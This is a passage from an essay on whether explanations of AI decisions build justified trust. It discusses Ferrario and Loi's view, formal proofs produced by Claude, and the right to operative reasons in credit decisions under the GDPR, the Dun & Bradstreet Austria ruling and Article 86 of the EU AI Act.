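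Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a large example. Working with the company Theorem, Anthropic had Claude prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source software libraries. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Such proofs used to take experts years, which made them impractical for most software.

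A person can trust Claude's computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem without knowing why Claude tried one line of argument before another. Few people could read the proof, which has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026). Andrew Wiles's original proof has 129 pages and took months to verify.

A proof completely justifies its conclusion but does not give the operative reasons for what the model did. The bank's letter about debt also gives only a justification, and it failed as a basis for trust. But high debt only counts in favour of a refusal, whereas a valid proof guarantees that its conclusion is true.

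### Explanations as a form of monitoring

Ferrario and Loi argue that explanations are unlikely to give a user justified trust in an AI system. They define trust more narrowly than Mayer and colleagues, as relying on something with little or no monitoring. Monitoring includes anything a user does to check an output, such as discussing it with a colleague. They describe four kinds of physician, who differ in how much they monitor a medical AI system and in whether they have good grounds for believing it trustworthy:

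| | Little monitoring | Much monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| **Good grounds for belief** | Has used the system many times and learned its error patterns | Finds the system useful, but only under supervision |
| **No good grounds for belief** | Likes the interface, or has heard praise from colleagues | Started the job a few days ago and has never used the system |

Only the physician in the top left has the kind of trust that Ferrario and Loi think explanations would have to foster. This physician checks less *because* of a justified belief that the system is trustworthy. An explanation would therefore have to reduce monitoring by helping to justify that belief.

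Ferrario and Loi doubt that an explanation can do either. An explanation of one diagnosis doesn't show how often the system is right, which testing measures. And a physician who studies an explanation before deciding whether to accept a diagnosis is monitoring the system, so by their definition the physician isn't trusting it.

Ferrario and Loi accept that explanations can help engineers repair a system before a hospital uses it, but reply that the trust then rests on tests of the repaired system.

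They give much the same reply to the suggestion that a physician who has monitored a system for a while, with good results, may reasonably monitor it less. In their view, explanations can raise trust in future cases only if they led to repairs that independent tests have confirmed. This condition seems too strict. Suppose a physician reads faithful explanations of 200 diagnoses from skin images and finds that the network relied on the lesion every time. The physician has learned something about what the network will rely on in future cases, even if nobody has repaired anything.

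### Trusting a doctor who does not fully trust the machine

Ferrario and Loi make an exception for the public. Patients usually depend on a physician and the AI system the physician uses, a pair that Ferrario and Loi call the "AI-user dyad". Explanations can make the pair more reliable by helping the physician catch the system's mistakes.

In their example, a dermatologist disagrees with a network's answer about whether a skin lesion is cancer. The network is more accurate on average than dermatologists with similar experience, so the dermatologist hesitates to overrule it. A heatmap then shows that the pixels that contributed most to the network's answer are far from the lesion, and the dermatologist decides to ignore the network. The patient has reason to trust the pair because the dermatologist did not fully trust the network.

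Ferrario and Loi add that large test records for such pairs are hard to produce and patients are unlikely to see them. Explainability can therefore serve as a substitute sign of reliability. The same argument should apply to a new network that has had few tests, although they don't extend it that far.

The exception depends on whether explanations improve the pair's decisions, which Ferrario and Loi leave to experiments. An accurate system leaves little room for improvement. Suppose the network is right in 90% of cases and the dermatologist corrects 30% of its errors. If the dermatologist also overrules 2% of the network's right answers, the pair is right in 91.2% of cases (0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.3). If the dermatologist overrules 5% of them, the pair is right in 88.5% of cases, and patients would be better off with the network alone. Several of the experiments on reliance found that explanations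 made people more likely to accept wrong answers, which would reduce the number of errors they correct.

### The limits of track records and proofs

A system's track record is evidence only of how it will perform under similar conditions. Suppose the bank's system correctly assesses 96% of applicants with a domestic credit history and 50% of those with only a foreign one. If 1 in 100 applicants in the tests had only a foreign history, overall accuracy would be about 95.5%. If the bank then opened a branch where half the applicants had only a foreign history, accuracy there would be 73%, even though the system had not changed.

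A faithful explanation could have warned the bank by showing how heavily the score depended on the domestic history. A reliabilist can answer that the bank should have tested the system on more of these applicants. Ferrario and Loi similarly argue that it is a mistake to put more faith in an explainable model tested on limited data than in an unexplained one that has succeeded in many more cases of more diverse kinds. That is fair, but the bank can only test for conditions it has thought of, and knowing what the system relies on is a good way to identify them.

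A proof covers every case that falls under its statement and nothing else. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the software proofs apply only to 239 specified points where test programs feed data into the libraries, to inputs under 64 MB, and to a mathematical model of one type of processor running Linux. They show that the programs exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. A library that converted dates wrongly but exited normally would still meet that standard.

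The same problem would arise if the bank obtained a proof that changing an applicant's postcode never changes the decision. The proof would rule out direct use of the postcode, but not the use of a stand-in such as the branch where the person applied. And many claims that matter to a bank, such as that a particular applicant will default, have no proof.

### Reasons owed to the person affected

An applicant who learns that a system is right 95% of the time still can't tell whether it was wrong to refuse them. They may be owed reasons so that they can contest the decision, even if those reasons don't increase anyone's trust.

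*Lost in Translation* (Wasserman Rozen, Gilad-Bachrach and Elkin-Koren, 2023) examines what giving reasons achieves in law. People who have to give reasons tend to make better decisions. Giving reasons also respects the autonomy of the person affected, supports their right to a fair process, and strengthens the authority of the institution that decides.

Wasserman Rozen and colleagues argue that giving reasons serves four purposes in law: making decisions better and more just, supporting due process, affirming human agency, and strengthening the decision-maker's authority. They argue that software for explaining AI decisions largely fails at the first three. For example, people may decide more carefully when they expect to be asked why, but a model feels no such social pressure. The software may be very good at the fourth, because it can lead people to trust the institution. A company could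 therefore gain trust from explanations that hardly protect the people affected. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues urge regulators to reconsider the pursuit of a right to explanation for AI.

European judges have instead strengthened that right. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a dispute that began when a mobile operator refused a customer, CK, a phone contract for 10 euros a month. The operator relied on an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, which had found her not creditworthy. The agency sent CK a score and told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally. But the score it sent her indicated very good credit standing, so this account could hardly explain the refusal.

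The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that a company makes solely by automated means and that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that this gives people a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so a company can't comply just by handing over a formula or a detailed description of every step. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result.

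The court based this on the right to contest a decision, which people can't use properly without understanding the reasons for the decision. Its argument doesn't depend on whether explanations increase trust.

The ruling also limits how far companies can rely on secrecy. A company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much of it the person may see. The court held that EU law does not allow a blanket rule like Austria's, which generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

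### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR right covers only decisions made solely by automated means, which leaves out many cases where a loan officer makes the final decision. *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for companies that use AI, points out that Article 86 also covers decisions that a person helps make. The decision must be based on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. It must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

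That person can ask the organisation that made the decision to explain clearly what part the AI system played in it and what the decision's "main elements" were. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide this right.

Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the general starting date in *Article 113* of the Act. In July 2026 the EU postponed some of the Act's other rules through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The general date did not change, according to *Digital Omnibus AI*, a summary by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte. The postponed rules are in the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, and Article 86 is in a different chapter. Those rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are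 high-risk because they are part of certain regulated products.

Article 86 may reach few systems for now. It applies only to high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. Under the Omnibus, if a high-risk system is already on the market or in use when those rules take effect, the Act will cover the organisations that provide or use it only if its design changes significantly after that date. Read literally, this would exempt a private bank from Article 86 for any credit-scoring system that it introduces before 2 December 2027 and then leaves unchanged. For systems intended for public authorities, providers and users have until 2 August 2030 to comply. Someone who is refused a loan by a fully automated system today therefore has a stronger case under the GDPR than under Article 86.

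### Which kind of reason the law requires

Before the 2025 ruling, it was unclear whether the GDPR required operative or justifying reasons. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) cite the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt's view that data protection law requires a justification of the decision-making, not an explanation of its internal workings. They add that the Court of Justice would eventually have to settle how much explanation the GDPR requires.

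Much of the answer to this question is in the words "actually applied". The bank's letter about debt would not comply, however reasonable the bank's debt limit may be, because the debt played no part in the procedure the bank actually applied. The court also held that Dun & Bradstreet must explain how the real assessment of CK produced its result.

Justifying reasons matter once CK knows the operative reason, which she needs in order to know what to contest. If she learns that her address lowered her score, she can argue that a person's address does not justify refusing a phone contract.

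The wording of Article 86 is less clear. The role of the AI system in a decision is a matter of what actually happened, but the "main elements" could be either kind of reason. Suppose the bank's system recommends a refusal because of the postcode, and a loan officer sees the high debt in the file and agrees. The officer could honestly name the debt as a main element, and it may have been the officer's own operative reason. The applicant would still need to know about the postcode to understand why the system recommended a refusal.

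### Explanations from an interested party

A right to operative reasons is worth much less if the company can choose which ones to reveal. Bordt and colleagues distinguish cooperative settings, such as a team debugging its own model, from adversarial ones, where those giving and receiving an explanation have opposing interests. A refused applicant may use a bank's explanation to challenge the decision, so the bank has an incentive to provide one that the applicant can't contest. Someone who deals with the same people for years risks losing their trust by misleading them, but this risk is small in a one-off exchange.

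The bank would not have to lie. Bordt and colleagues show that post-hoc methods leave the company a great deal of choice:

- **The method.** They applied four methods to one model's prediction about one person, using 12 input features. One method found that the first feature contributed strongly, while another gave the most weight to the ninth.
- **The model.** Two models trained on diabetes data agreed on 94% of predictions, but the explanations could differ even for a patient on whom the models agreed.
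- **The comparison group.** In a simple artificial example, comparing a person with everyone instead of only with their own group moved almost all the influence from one feature to another.
- **The counterfactual.** In a German credit dataset with 20 features, they found more than 100 different sets of changes for each person that would have altered the model's decision.

The last result is a problem for the Court of Justice's suggestion that it could be enough to tell people how different data would have changed the decision. If any of 100 changes would have got CK her contract, the credit agency could truthfully report the one least likely to cause it trouble.

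Bordt and colleagues conclude that a complicated model generally has no unique true reason for a decision. This is right in the sense that several incomplete accounts can all be true, as when high debt or low income alone would have led to a refusal. But other accounts are false. If a system refuses everyone from one postcode, debt is not the reason for those refusals, whatever explanation method is used, because changing an applicant's debt would not change the decision. A regulator could also narrow a bank's choice of explanation by fixing the method and the comparison group in advance, although the bank would still choose the model.

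Bordt and colleagues recommend that outside examiners ignore the company's explanations and test the system directly. To check whether the explanations match the decisions, an examiner must be able to submit applications and see the results. An examiner with that access can design their own tests for discrimination and no longer needs the explanations. Bordt and colleagues acknowledge that how much such tests can establish is still an open question.

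This is good advice for a regulator, but it doesn't help an applicant who sees only one decision and can't submit thousands of variations. The applicant still needs an explanation, and someone else has to check that it is true. The GDPR lets data protection authorities obtain from a company all the information they need for their work. An authority could therefore test the bank's system itself and compare the results with what the bank told the applicant.
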